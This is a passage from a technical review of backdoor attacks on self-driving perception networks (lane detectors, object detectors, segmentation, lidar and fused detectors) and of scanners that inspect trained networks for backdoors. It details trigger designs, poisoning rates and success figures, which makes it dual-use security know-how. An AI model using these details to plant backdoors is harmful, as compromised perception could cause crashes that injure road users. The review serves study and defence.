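| Shadow | 52.4 | 94.1 |
| Rain | 78.6 | 93.8 |
| Snow | 60.3 | 92.4 |

The 55% rate for the cones on LaneATT, in sunlight and in shadow, probably means they had almost no effect. On PolyLaneNet, a plain white square in the corner of the image scored about 53% under every condition, including the one it was trained for. A trigger that does nothing therefore appears to score about 53% in this test, perhaps because some lane points match the false positions anyway.

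The comparison gives the mud an advantage, because Zhang and colleagues always put the cones in the same place during training but put the mud at random positions. Han and colleagues had deliberately made the position part of the trigger to avoid accidental activation. Even so, the cones did better on PolyLaneNet when the trigger changed size, scoring 88.3% against 70.2% for the mud. Zhang and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the training images, compared with at most 2.8% in the first cone experiment. When they poisoned 1%, the mud's average success rate ranged from 66.8% to 88.2%, depending on the detector.

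The physical test used a JetBot, a small robot car, on an indoor model road. It drove along a straight section at 1 km/h, and Zhang and colleagues counted a success whenever it left its lane. They varied the camera angle and the lighting and ran each combination 20 times, for 180 runs in total:

| Setting | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirt on the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera level, daylight | 5% | 95% | 85% |
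| Camera tilted down, daylight | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Camera level, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

The 75% rate comes from 15 of 20 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%. The gap between the clean runs and the others is still too large to be chance. The cause is less clear because every run used the network with the backdoor. A dirty lens might also make a lane detector without the backdoor drift, and only runs with such a detector could show how much of the effect comes from the backdoor.

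Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that retraining on clean images weakens the backdoor somewhat, lowering its success rate by about 7 points after 50 passes through the data. They also say that the triggers in their poisoned images are fairly easy to see.

*Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) addresses this second weakness with an attack called DBALD. It uses an image generator to paint mud or a cone into the scene so that it blends in, and places it where the detector is most sensitive to changes. Unlike Han and colleagues' attacker, the DBALD attacker needs to know which type of detector the developer will train.

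On LaneATT, BadLANE's average success rate was 89.5% on the motorway images of TuSimple but only 54.6% on CULane, a larger dataset with busy city streets. The newer method, DBALD, reached 90.8% on TuSimple and 76.4% on CULane, so its advantage was mostly on city streets. An attack that works well on TuSimple may succeed much less often on the more varied roads that a carmaker's data would cover.

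Liao and colleagues then sorted the CULane images by lighting. With mud as the trigger, the success rate on LaneATT was 74.5% in normal conditions, 72.1% in shadow and 67.4% at night. With cones, the rates were 74.2%, 70.0% and 70.1%. At night, cones did better than mud on all four detectors, by 2.7 to 3.9 points, probably because a cone is easier to see in the dark. These results are more informative than those from simulated weather because the lighting was real, although the triggers were still added by software.

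The physical results were much weaker. On closed roads, Liao and colleagues photographed two types of real cone by day and by night. The attack's success rate was 57% on 100 photographs, and 62% on 50 photographs with mud. When software added rain, blur or partial cover to the cone photographs, the rate fell to between 45% and 49%. The researchers call these drops slight and the attack a real threat.

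The cones' 57% score overstates how well they worked if the photographs were scored in the same way as the dataset images. On the same detector and with the same goal, the white square scored 47% on CULane. If a failed trigger scores about 47%, the cones did only ten points better, and no better in simulated rain. That baseline is uncertain, since a very small version of DBALD's own mud trigger scored 32%. With only 100 photographs, the 57% also has a margin of error of about ten points either way. Photographs of the same roads without the cones would have shown how much the cones contributed.

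### What switches each trigger on

The studies say little about accidental activation, so the last column of this table lists plausible causes, not observed ones.

| Trigger | Preparation at the scene | What activates the backdoor | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a sign | Attach it | Any affected car passing | A similar sticker or note |
| Two cones | Place them | Any affected car passing | A cone knocked over beside another |
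| Rotated sign | Turn the sign | Any affected car passing | Wind or a collision |
| Laser spot | None | A person aiming a laser | Perhaps a coloured reflection |
| Fluorescent ink | Paint the sign | An ultraviolet lamp | Perhaps red graffiti of a similar shape |
| Dirt | Dirty the road or the lens | Any affected car passing, or the car with the dirty lens | Ordinary mud |

Yuan and colleagues criticize stickers and cones because they affect every passing car, so the attacker cannot choose the moment, and because someone has to come back to remove them. A laser avoids both problems, but people can see its spot and trace the light to its source. Yuan and colleagues rate their own ink above all of these, but it requires a visit to the sign beforehand, and the lamp loses strength beyond about 5 metres. A person with a lamp that close to a road sign is not obviously harder to notice than one with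 a laser 30 metres away.

An attacker can sometimes leave a trigger object in place without raising suspicion. Investigators who find two cones near a crash, for example, have no reason to suspect them. A laser leaves nothing at the scene, but the attack works only if the car's camera records the spot, so the spot remains in the footage if the car saves it.

Of the papers covered here, only Liao and colleagues' gives a figure for false alarms. They report a false-positive rate of 8.2% when separating harmless patterns in ordinary images from real triggers. It is unclear how many of these patterns would activate the backdoor, but probably fewer than 8.2% of images did, since clean accuracy on TuSimple fell by no more than 1.5 points. Even a much lower rate would matter on the road. At one activation per 10,000 images and ten images per second, the backdoor would activate about every 17 minutes.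 An error in a single image may do no harm, but a carmaker that reviews its test drives would have many chances to find the pattern.

### From edited images to production cars

When the trigger is simple, results on edited images can predict results on photographs well. In the rotation study, success rates on image files and photographs differed by less than 5 points at three of the four angles. The laser classifier was trained only on simulated spots and still worked on real ones. When Xu and colleagues replaced some of the simulated spots in the training data with real ones, the attack worked less well, which they attribute to the wider variety of the simulated spots. For cones and mud on the road, the gap was larger. DBALD fell from 74% on dataset images with mud to 62% on photographs, and it did worse on photographs with cones. Lane detection depends on the whole scene, so a new road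 changes more than the trigger does.

The photographs are also an easier test than a drive. In the laser and ink studies, the photographers used phones, chose their position, and either cropped the picture or stood close to the sign. As with adversarial stickers, a success rate per photograph doesn't translate directly into a success rate per approach by a car. The effect of a lane error also depends on the steering, because a system that smooths its path over several frames may ignore a brief error but follow one that lasts a second.

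The samples are small and not very independent. Thirty photographs of one stop sign against one background are weak evidence about stop signs in general, even if the attack works in all of them. Twenty runs along one piece of model road have the same problem. The laser study has the most varied set, with 32 types of sign.

These studies used a research kit, a small ground vehicle and a toy-sized robot, not production cars, and the researchers had trained all the networks themselves. TuSimple's 3,626 training images are a tiny fraction of what a carmaker collects, though that may matter less if an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned images than on their share of the data, as Manoj and Blum's theory predicts. A production car may also have lidar, maps and a memory for signs, any of which could correct the network's error or limit the damage.

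Outsiders will find it hard to close this gap. Wang and colleagues could test adversarial stickers on borrowed or rented cars because those attacks need no access to the network. A backdoor test needs a poisoned network in the car, and only the manufacturer can install one without breaking into its systems. A carmaker could run the experiment on a test track, comparing a poisoned copy of its network with a clean one.

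## Backdoors in object detection, segmentation and LiDAR

A sign classifier gives one label per image, so a backdoor can only make that label wrong. An object detector outputs a list, and a backdoor can change any part of it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, write this list for an image x as

$$F_\Theta(x) = \{(\hat{b}_j, \hat{y}_j, s_j)\}_{j=1}^{M}$$

Each of the M predictions has a box $\hat{b}_j$, a class $\hat{y}_j$ and a confidence score $s_j$. The training labels are also a list, with a box $b_i$ and a class $y_i$ for every object. In simplified form, the training loss adds up two terms per object:

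$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i} \left[ \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}(\hat{y}_i, y_i) + \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{box}}(\hat{b}_i, b_i) \right]$$

The class term grows when the class is wrong, the box term grows when the box is in the wrong place or is the wrong size, and λ sets their relative weight. Falsifying one entry in the list mainly affects what the network learns about that object. If the entry for a car is missing, the detector learns to treat that part of the image as background.

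A planner reacts differently to each kind of error:

| Fault | Example | What the planner works with |
|---|---|---|
| An object vanishes | No box for a stopped car | A free lane, so it may keep its speed |
| A false object appears | A box on an empty road | An obstacle, so it may brake or swerve |
| A box moves or changes size | The box around a car shrinks | A gap that looks bigger than it is |
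| A class changes | A pedestrian becomes a car | The right position, but a wrong forecast of movement |
| The whole scene fails | No boxes, or a flood of false ones | An empty road, or no usable path |

A shrunken box can cause a collision. Suppose the car ahead is 4.5 metres long and its box shrinks to a tenth of that length around the same centre. The rear of the car then seems about 2 metres farther away than it is, so a planner that aims to stop 2 metres behind it would touch it. A changed class can also be dangerous, because the system forecasts the movements of people and vehicles differently. If it classifies a person about to cross the road as a parked car, it may expect them to stay at the kerb.

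### Camera detectors

According to *Mirage*, *BadDet* (2022) brought together four attacks on camera detectors, all using falsified labels. They make objects vanish, create false ones, or change the class of either a single object or every object in the image. *Detector Collapse* (2024) targeted the whole scene, either to overload the detector with false objects or to blind it.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues tested six attack goals on DETR, a transformer-based object detector. Their attacker is a model provider who controls all of the training and publishes the detector for download. The trigger is a mug, which they photographed from several angles and pasted into the images. They trained the detector on about 118,000 everyday photographs from COCO, which cover 80 classes of object, and tested it on 5,000 more.

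Position is a particular problem for detectors, because a real object appears in a different part of the image in every frame. For comparison, the researchers rebuilt the attack from the BadNets paper with the trigger always in the top left corner during training. They then moved each trigger across the test images in steps of 50 pixels. The results, in percent, were:

| Intended fault | Clean accuracy (mAP) | Success, trigger in the corner | Success, average over all positions | BadNets attack, average over all positions |
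|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every object becomes a "person" | 70.2 | 84.7 | 82.6 | 4.5 |
| Every object gets a wrong class | 70.0 | 83.1 | 79.1 | 7.3 |
| False objects of one class | 72.2 | 100 | 99.6 | 27.4 |
| False objects of random classes | 64.4 | 99.7 | 96.9 | 58.3 |
| All objects of one class vanish | 71.7 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 9.7 |
| All objects vanish | 71.1 | 97.7 | 90.6 | 16.2 |

A detector trained on clean data had an accuracy of 72.2% on ordinary images, so only the attack with random false objects noticeably reduced accuracy on them. The BadNets attack succeeded at least 84% of the time when its trigger was in the same corner as in training, but it mostly failed elsewhere, which would make it nearly useless on a road. The mug trigger worked almost anywhere in the image.

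The success rates in the table use different criteria for different attacks. Under the study's formula, a class change succeeds if at least one box in the image has the wrong class, while a disappearance succeeds only if the detector misses every object concerned. If a clean detector, one without a backdoor, misclassified 3% of objects, an image with 12 objects would have a 31% chance of containing at least one error and therefore counting as a successful attack. The study gives no success rates for a clean detector, so the class-change figures are harder to interpret than those for disappearance.

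The attack also needs far more poisoned data than the cone and sign attacks, with a poisoning rate of 30% for class changes and 70% for disappearances. A dishonest model provider can poison that much data, but an annotation firm would struggle to falsify the labels of most images unnoticed. The study used real photographs of the mug but did not put a mug in front of a camera, and its test images were not driving scenes.

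### A class for every pixel

The training label for a segmentation network is a map that gives every pixel a class, so an attacker can relabel a region of any shape. Earlier studies only turned objects into background. *Poisoning the Pixels* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of change on BDD100K, a driving dataset with 10,000 images labelled for segmentation: cars into road, road into cars, cars into people, and pavement into road. An ordinary detector has no equivalent of the last change, because it doesn't put boxes around pavements. A planner that relies on the network's map to find drivable space could choose a path across the pavement.

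The attacker in this study can alter a small share of the images and their label maps but does not know which network the victim will train. The attack's success rates were 91% to 98% across three networks. The study interprets a rate above 90% as meaning that most of a car's pixels get the wrong label. If 94% of them do, a car that fills 20,000 pixels still has about 1,200 correctly labeled pixels. Whether the planner reacts to those depends on how the software treats small leftover patches.

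These rates are for the most favourable classes. When the researchers tried to make the network label other objects as road, they succeeded for 80% of bicycles, 75% of people, 41% of riders and motorcycles, and only 1% of trains. They attribute the result for trains to the dataset containing too few of them for the network to learn from. For road safety, the 75% for people matters at least as much as the 94% for cars, because pedestrians have no bodywork to protect them.

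Zhang, Tian and colleagues conclude that the attacks largely preserve accuracy on clean images, but this depends on the network. They measure accuracy as mean intersection over union, the average overlap between predicted and true regions across all classes. ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three networks, lost less than one point compared with ordinary training. PSPNet, an older network, scored 58.9% without an attack and lost 8 to 10 points in three of the four attacks. A developer who had trained a clean PSPNet for comparison would probably have noticed the drop.

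Two other versions of the attack are narrower. One affects only the car that carries the trigger, with a success rate of about 90% for a single car. The other targets only red cars that carry the trigger, with success rates between 90% and 99%. Someone who found the trigger and tried it on a blue car might conclude that it was harmless. The published rates don't include triggered cars of other colours, so they don't show how often the backdoor affects those cars too.

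The researchers also attacked Segment Anything, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever object the user points to. The attacks could distort an outline, erase it or add a false one, each with a success rate of about 91%. The test images showed laboratory vessels, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about driving.

### How a lidar detector sees a car

Each point in a lidar point cloud has a position and an intensity, the strength of the reflected laser pulse. *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2022), the first study of backdoors in lidar detectors, divides the detectors into three families. Projection-based detectors turn the cloud into a flat image, often a view from above, voxel-based detectors divide the space into small blocks, and point-based detectors work on the points directly. PointPillars, which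 appears in several of the studies below, divides the scene into vertical columns and summarizes each column as one cell of an image from above.

A point cloud is much sparser than a photograph. If neighbouring laser beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically, the points at 20 metres are about 7 cm apart sideways and 14 cm apart in height. A pedestrian 50 cm wide and 1.7 metres tall then returns roughly 87 points at 20 metres and about 10 at 60 metres.

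A yellow square of paper would hardly show up in a lidar point cloud. A trigger has to add points, as a solid object does, or change the intensity of existing points, as a reflective surface does.

### Luggage that hides a car

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used ordinary objects on a car's roof as triggers. They assume the attacker can supply some of the training data, for instance by sending in recordings as a user, and can change the labels. The attacker also knows which type of detector the developer will train. The attacker wants the detector to miss any car that carries the trigger, which could cause a rear-end collision.

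In tests on KITTI, the trigger was a simulated ball with a radius of 40 cm. At a poisoning rate of 14%, the PIXOR detector missed 92% of the cars with the ball on the roof. On ordinary scenes, it found 7% fewer cars than one trained on clean data. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the attack still succeeded more than 50% of the time. Other detectors were less vulnerable, with attack success rates of 83% for PointPillars and 63% for VoxelNet. The researchers suggest that VoxelNet was less vulnerable because its training already includes randomly altered scenes.

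They then tested the poisoned detector on a real road, driving a car with a lidar on its roof towards a black Honda sedan, from 30 metres away to 5 metres. The figures below are for the version of the attack that worked best.

| Object on the sedan's roof | Situation | Lidar samples | Sedan missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag, as in training | Sedan parked | 187 | 96% |
| Cargo bag, as in training | Sedan moving | 256 | 95% |
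| Exercise ball, as in training | Sedan parked | 130 | 97% |
| Exercise ball, as in training | Another car passing | 177 | 92% |
| Cardboard box instead of the bag | Sedan parked | 194 | 76% |
| Suitcase instead of the bag | Sedan parked | 191 | 76% |

When the other car passed, the detector still found it, so the backdoor hid only the sedan with the ball. This is better physical evidence than the photographs and example videos in most of the camera studies, because the sensor, the car and the object were all real and the samples came from a moving vehicle. However, the samples came from only one sedan in a few places, and the road results don't include how often a detector without the backdoor misses a sedan with a bag on its roof.

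The researchers present the results for the box and the suitcase as a sign of robustness, but they are also a weakness of the attack. A backdoor that responds to most luggage would activate on many cars packed for a holiday. A carmaker testing its detector on recordings of ordinary summer traffic would probably find that it often misses cars with loaded roofs, even if nobody suspected an attack.

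To test how well people notice the tampering, the researchers also showed 50 online participants point clouds poisoned with a less conspicuous version of the attack and asked them to mark all the vehicles. Participants recognized the planted shapes as vehicles in only 13.5% of the observations. Professional annotators would probably do better, but a sparse point cloud is hard for anyone to check by eye.

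### Smaller triggers

A large ball on a roof is conspicuous, so later studies looked for less obvious triggers. *Mirage* describes *BadLiDet* (2023) as an attack that makes small changes to the raw point cloud, does not depend on a particular trigger shape and works on several detectors. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) argue in *MOBA* that such digital triggers often fail with a real sensor because they ignore how materials reflect laser light. Their trigger is a flat reflective plate that looks like a "Baby on Board" sign in a car's rear window.

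Their attacker poisons a public dataset, including the labels, and knows the wavelength of the lidar. The researchers trained detectors on KITTI with a poisoning rate of 15%. They then recorded about 500 scenes with a real lidar and camera, and with the plate on a real car. The backdoor was meant to make the box around the car shrink. The success rates, in percent, were:

| Detector | BadLiDet | Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Chaturvedi and colleagues |
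|---|---|---|---|
| VoxelNet | 49.7 | 43.3 | 93.9 |
| SECOND | 40.2 | 34.3 | 94.0 |
| PointPillars | 46.2 | 39.5 | 90.2 |

Chaturvedi and colleagues rebuilt both older attacks with the small plate as the trigger, so the comparison is not a fair test of them. Its figures do not contradict the 96% for a cargo bag.

These figures also seem to come from far fewer than 500 test samples. The paper gives success rates of 91.67%, 88.88% and 96.42% for views from the left, from straight behind and from the right. These match 11 of 12, 8 of 9 and 27 of 28 samples, or 46 of 49 in total, which is 93.87%, exactly the overall rate for VoxelNet. If the test did use 49 samples, a two-point difference between detectors is one sample, but the gap between 94% and 50% is still far too large to be chance.

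The paper defines success for this attack as the proportion by which the boxes shrink, but the figures look like counts. A separate measure, average precision, still supports the result. It was between 1% and 9% for the three detectors on scenes with the trigger, compared with about 90% on clean scenes.

### Turning a pedestrian into a car

*Mirage* assumes the weakest attacker of these lidar studies, since the labels stay correct and the attacker doesn't know the victim's network. In each poisoned scene, a correctly labelled car carries the trigger. The attacker wants the trained detector to report a pedestrian or cyclist with the trigger as a car. At the main poisoning rate of 0.5%, 16 of the 3,260 training scenes contained the trigger.

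Parsons and Li tested a PointPillars detector on 100 scenes with a triggered pedestrian and 100 with a triggered cyclist. As a control, they poisoned a second detector with a random cluster of points of the same size. The results, in percent, were:

| | Optimized trigger | Random cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian reported as a car | 63 | 29 |
| Pedestrian vanished | 37 | 71 |
| Cyclist reported as a car | 83 | 55 |
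| Cyclist vanished | 15 | 45 |

The headline figure of 73% is the average of 63% and 83%. The control, a random cluster, averaged 42%, so the optimization accounts for 31 points. The detector missed nearly every pedestrian and cyclist with either the optimized or the random cluster. For the person on the road, this may matter more than whether the detector reports a car in their place.

It is unclear how much of this the backdoor causes. Both detectors were poisoned, so the comparison includes no clean detector. The test also added about 1,000 points to each victim, more than ten times what a pedestrian at 20 metres returns in the example above, and such a dense cluster might confuse a clean detector too. With the same beam spacing, a real object about as big as the trigger, roughly 2 metres across, would return about 320 points at 20 metres and 36 at 60 metres. The digital trigger is therefore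 much denser than a real one could be at those distances, which supports the researchers' statement that physical feasibility remains an open question.

The scoring was also lenient. A "car" counted if it appeared within 3 metres of the trigger with at least 10% confidence. The results come from a single training run. On SECOND, another detector, the researchers raised the poisoning rate to 10% and loosened the scoring further, but the optimized trigger produced a car in only 47.5% of cases and the random cluster in 56.5%. When the required confidence was 50%, the rates were 25.5% for the optimized trigger and 8% for the random cluster. The optimized trigger produced high-confidence cars more often, but most attempts on SECOND failed at a confidence level that a planner might use.

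Clean accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 57.5%. The control's accuracy fell slightly more, so the cause was probably the short extra training rather than the trigger. A customer who compared the detector with the original would still see a six-point drop.

### Does a second sensor help?

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggested combining lidar with cameras or radar as a defence but did not test it. The idea is most convincing for late fusion, because a camera network without a backdoor would still detect the sedan with the bag on its roof. The system then needs a rule for when the sensors disagree. If it accepts an object that only one sensor detects, an attacker has to fool both to hide a car but only one to create a false car. If it requires both sensors to agree, the attacker has to fool only one to hide a car but both to create a false one.

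In early fusion, a single network learns from its training labels how much to rely on each sensor, and a backdoor can exploit this. Chaturvedi and colleagues poisoned MVX-Net, a detector that combines camera features with lidar points, and put the trigger only in the lidar data. The camera images in the poisoned samples were unaltered and showed the car clearly, but the network learned from the false labels to disregard them when the trigger was present. In tests with the real plate, the box-shrinking attack succeeded 95.9% of the time, slightly more often than on the lidar-only detectors.

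The camera seemed to help against attacks meant to make the car vanish. The success rate was 58.3% on MVX-Net, compared with 95.3% on VoxelNet, which uses only lidar. But the camera gave less protection than these rates suggest, because average precision on the triggered scenes still fell by 99.8%. Most of the surviving boxes must have been too inaccurate or too uncertain to count. A badly placed box is better than none, because a planner might brake for it, but the planner could misjudge the distance.

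*BadFusion* (2024) attacks this kind of detector with a trigger in the camera image and leaves the lidar data untouched. Chaturvedi and colleagues report a success rate of 63.3% for it on MVX-Net, but they moved its trigger into the lidar data to match their own tests, so that figure is a poor measure of the original attack. The two studies suggest that a fused network can learn a backdoor through either sensor, so adding a sensor to such a network also adds a place for a trigger.

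The sensors provide independent checks only if their networks learn from independent data. Datasets such as KITTI pair camera images with lidar scans of the same scene, and the same 3D boxes often label both. A developer who wants late fusion to protect against poisoned labels would have to use separate annotators, or at least compare the networks' outputs on the same recordings and investigate where they differ.

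### From a wrong box to a wrong manoeuvre

The studies of detection, segmentation and lidar measured the networks' outputs but not what a planner did with them. Even the road test with the Honda counted missing boxes. The tracking module is the first stage that might filter out an error.

Suppose a lidar produces ten scans per second and the car approaches the sedan at 5 metres per second. The car then goes from 30 to 5 metres away in 50 scans. If the detector misses the sedan in 96% of those scans, it detects the sedan in about two. A tracker that needs three detections in a row before it reports a new object would almost certainly never report the sedan. A tracker that accepts a single detection would report it on 87% of approaches, but would also report more false objects.

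A car that the tracker is already following is harder to hide, because the Kalman filter estimates its position through short gaps in detection. If the tracker drops an object after five missed scans in a row, a 96% miss rate gives an 82% chance that all five scans in a given run will miss the car. At the 58.3% miss rate measured on the fused detector, the chance is 7%.

These figures assume that the misses are independent, which they probably aren't. A detector might miss the sedan in every scan from 30 to 10 metres and detect it too late to brake, so researchers would need to publish the miss rate by distance as well as the average.

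An occupancy grid built directly from laser points may give better protection than the tracker. In the road test, the backdoor removed the sedan's box, but its laser points were still in the cloud. A planner using such a grid should still find an obstacle there, without knowing that it is a car. The grid does not help against a false object, and a system that uses only cameras has no laser points to build it from.

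Closed-loop simulation, in which the simulated car's actions change what its sensors record next, would show how tracking, an occupancy grid and several sensors work together. The closest evidence on manoeuvres comes from the lane-detection backdoor that made a research vehicle leave the road and the false signs that caused emergency stops in a driving simulation. In both cases, the vehicle acted on a false output. Nobody has shown in the same way that a car with all these parts would hit an object hidden by a backdoor.

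Some newer systems don't use a list of boxes. Instead, a planner can use a video world model to compare possible actions before choosing one. An attack like *BadDreamer* could then make the model predict the wrong future, for example that the car ahead will keep moving when it is about to stop. A tracker or an occupancy grid can't check this forecast in advance, because the sensors haven't yet recorded the moments it covers. The system can compare the forecast with the next frames, but by then the car may already have acted on it.

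## Inspecting a trained model for a backdoor

Trackers, maps and extra sensors can correct some of the errors that a backdoor causes, but it is safer to find the backdoor before the network goes into a car. A carmaker might buy a finished network that it can run on any image and whose weights it can read. It would have some clean, correctly labelled images of its own, but it would not have the seller's training data or know the trigger. The teams in the TrojAI programme worked under much the same conditions.

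Without the trigger, the buyer can't measure an attack success rate. A scanner (software that checks networks for backdoors) has to look for indirect evidence in the network's weights or behaviour.

### Searching for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019, uses a simple difference between classifiers with and without a backdoor. To make a clean network read every sign as a speed limit, someone would have to change a large part of each image. If the network has a backdoor for that class, a patch the size of the trigger is enough. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends all images to a given class, and repeats the search for every class. This is trigger inversion, because the search starts from the wrong answer and works back to an input change that produces it. For a class t, the search solves

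$$\min_{m, \Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \mathcal{L}\Big(F_\Theta\big((1-m) \odot x + m \odot \Delta\big),\, t\Big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here X is the buyer's set of clean images, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m has a number from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and the pattern Δ has a colour for each pixel. Where the mask is 0, the image is unchanged, and where it is 1, the pattern replaces the image. The weights Θ stay fixed. The loss falls as the network assigns more images to class t, and the last term adds a penalty for each pixel the patch covers. The algorithm adjusts λ, the penalty per pixel, so that the network still assigns about 99% of the images to class t.

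The buyer then has one mask size $s_t$ per class and looks for a class whose mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse measures this with an anomaly index:

$$A_t = \frac{|s_t - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes are normally distributed. The method flags a class if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

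Suppose a classifier distinguishes nine types of sign. For eight of them, the smallest masks cover 58, 62, 64, 66, 69, 71, 75 and 80 pixels. For "speed limit", the mask covers only 12. The median is 66 and the median distance from it is 5, so the denominator is 7.4. The index for "speed limit" is 54 divided by 7.4, or 7.3, far above the cut-off. Using the standard deviation would have given only 2.5, because the small mask inflates the standard deviation.

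The search also produces a candidate trigger that the buyer can look at and paste onto other images. It may not look like the attacker's original, since the search stops at any small patch that works.

The cut-off of 2 can flag many clean networks. If the mask sizes of a clean network followed a normal distribution, each class would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. A network for 43 types of sign would then have at least one such class 63% of the time. A buyer can choose a better cut-off by running the method on clean networks of the same kind.

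Neural Cleanse also relies on the trigger being small and working on every class. Many of TrojAI's triggers didn't meet these conditions. As Reese and colleagues explain, some changed only one type of sign into one other type. The engineers also pasted the same patch onto other signs and kept those labels correct, so the network learned to ignore it there. To find such a trigger among 43 types of sign, a buyer has to search every ordered pair of classes, which takes 1,806 searches instead of 43. Other triggers were colour filters over the whole image, which no small mask can reproduce.

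The TrojAI teams improved the search in several ways. K-Arm runs it a few steps at a time, mostly on the class that currently looks most suspicious, which cuts scanning time by 62% to 99%. It chooses the class using both the size of each mask and how fast the mask is shrinking. In one TrojAI model, the attacker's target class had a larger mask than many others until the fifth round, so a method that dropped the classes with the largest masks early could have missed it. UNICORN also searches over transformations of the image, which lets it recover filters as well as patches.

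*EX-RAY* addresses false alarms from natural vulnerabilities. It compares the neurons that a recovered trigger affects with those that normally separate the two classes. If the two sets largely match, it treats the trigger as natural. According to Reese and colleagues, adding this check improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25%.

### Reading the weights

Weight analysis looks for traces of the backdoor in the network's weights, without running the network on images. The simplest version uses only the last layer of a classifier. Each class has a row of weights in that layer, which the network multiplies by its features to get the class's score. If a trigger sends every image to one class, that class must score highest whatever other features are present. Reese and colleagues report that its row usually contains unusually many positive weights, provided the features are never negative, as in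 most common networks.

The buyer can add up each row and apply Dixon's Q-test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample, to the sums. Q is the gap between the largest sum and the next largest, divided by the full range. Suppose nine of ten classes have sums that range from 11 to 17, and the tenth has a sum of 29. Then Q is 12 divided by 18, or 0.67, well above the outlier threshold of about 0.47 for ten classes at the 95% level. How much the sums vary naturally depends on the type of network, so here too it helps to calibrate the test on clean networks.

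Most weight analysis in TrojAI went further and trained a second classifier to recognise backdoors. Each training example is a whole network with the label "clean" or "poisoned". One approach summarises each layer by statistics such as the mean, the spread and the largest values. Another feeds the weights directly into logistic regression:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(W^\top T + b)}}$$

T is a list of the network's weights, W and b are the parameters the scanner learns, and $\hat{y}$ is its estimate of the probability of a backdoor. Since a network has millions of weights, the scanner keeps only the 1,000 that best separate networks with a backdoor from those without one.

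The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary, which is a problem for this method. Two networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so the weight at a given position may have a different role in each. The researchers therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size. They tested the method on 250 vision transformers trained on German traffic signs, half of them poisoned, and held back a tenth of the models for each evaluation.

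AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting raised the AUC on the traffic sign models from 0.44 to 0.90.

Sorting made detection worse on TrojAI's networks from September 2022, where the AUC for one type of network fell from 1.00 to 0.80. Those networks had typically started from the same pretrained weights, so their neurons already lined up and sorting only discarded information. A buyer therefore needs to know how a network was initialized to decide whether to use sorting.

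This approach needs a collection of clean and poisoned networks similar to the one under inspection. A carmaker with an unusual network would have to train dozens or hundreds of copies itself and choose which backdoors to plant in the poisoned ones. The scanner may miss kinds of backdoor that are not in the collection. Backdoors are also harder to detect in larger networks, which can spread the change over more weights. Even when the scanner correctly flags a network, it does not identify the trigger, so the buyer can show the seller only a score.

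### Why object detectors are harder to inspect

Neural Cleanse relies on each image having a single label. On an object detector, the search must cover which class of object to attack, which class it should become, where the patch goes and which of thousands of candidate boxes should change. With 80 classes, there are 6,320 ordered pairs of classes. Reese and colleagues report that existing scanners for classifiers, including Neural Cleanse, needed an average of 50 hours per object detector, while TrojAI allowed ten minutes. A backdoor that shrinks boxes may have no wrong class to search for.

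Weight analysis with logistic regression reached an AUC of up to 0.96 on TrojAI's first set of object detectors, which covered two types of network trained on one dataset. On the next set, which mixed more types of network and several datasets, the same method scored between 0.51 and 0.56 in every configuration, hardly better than guessing. A scanner based on layer statistics reached 0.75 on that set.

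ODSCAN, from one of the TrojAI teams, makes trigger inversion fast enough for detectors. It first uses a few clean images to pick the most suspicious-looking pairs of classes. For each pair, such as cat and dog, it pastes a patch near objects of the first class and optimises the patch so that nearby boxes change to the second class. It restricts the patch to a polygon because a trigger on a real object is most likely some kind of patch. The search starts with all the candidate boxes and after a few steps keeps only those moving most clearly towards the second class.

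The last step is to decide whether the recovered patch is a real trigger. This is difficult because ordinary adversarial patches can succeed more than 50% of the time on clean detectors, while the search often recovers only a rough copy of a planted trigger, which succeeds 50% to 70% of the time. ODSCAN therefore also measures the detector's confidence in the wrong boxes. On 594 TrojAI models, about half of them poisoned, its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

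Another approach compares the two stages of detectors such as Faster R-CNN with each other. If the backdoor is mainly in the classification stage, the first stage may still propose a pedestrian's region while the second calls it background. Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Object Detection*, measures the disagreement for each proposed region as

$$s_i = |r_i - p_i|$$

where $r_i$ is the first stage's score for region i and $p_i$ is the second stage's. The method, module inconsistency analysis, ignores small differences, averages the rest and flags the model if the average is above 0.58. Zhang trained four types of two-stage detector five times each with and without a backdoor that makes objects vanish. The average scores were 0.46 to 0.55 for the clean versions and 0.61 to 0.72 for the poisoned ones.

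All four types fell on the correct side of the cut-off, but two did so by only 0.03. More importantly for a buyer, Zhang's algorithm takes images that contain the trigger, and the poisoned scores come from such images. The method is therefore better suited to confirming a suspicion that a particular object is a trigger than to screening a purchased network.

### DistScan and the raw predictions

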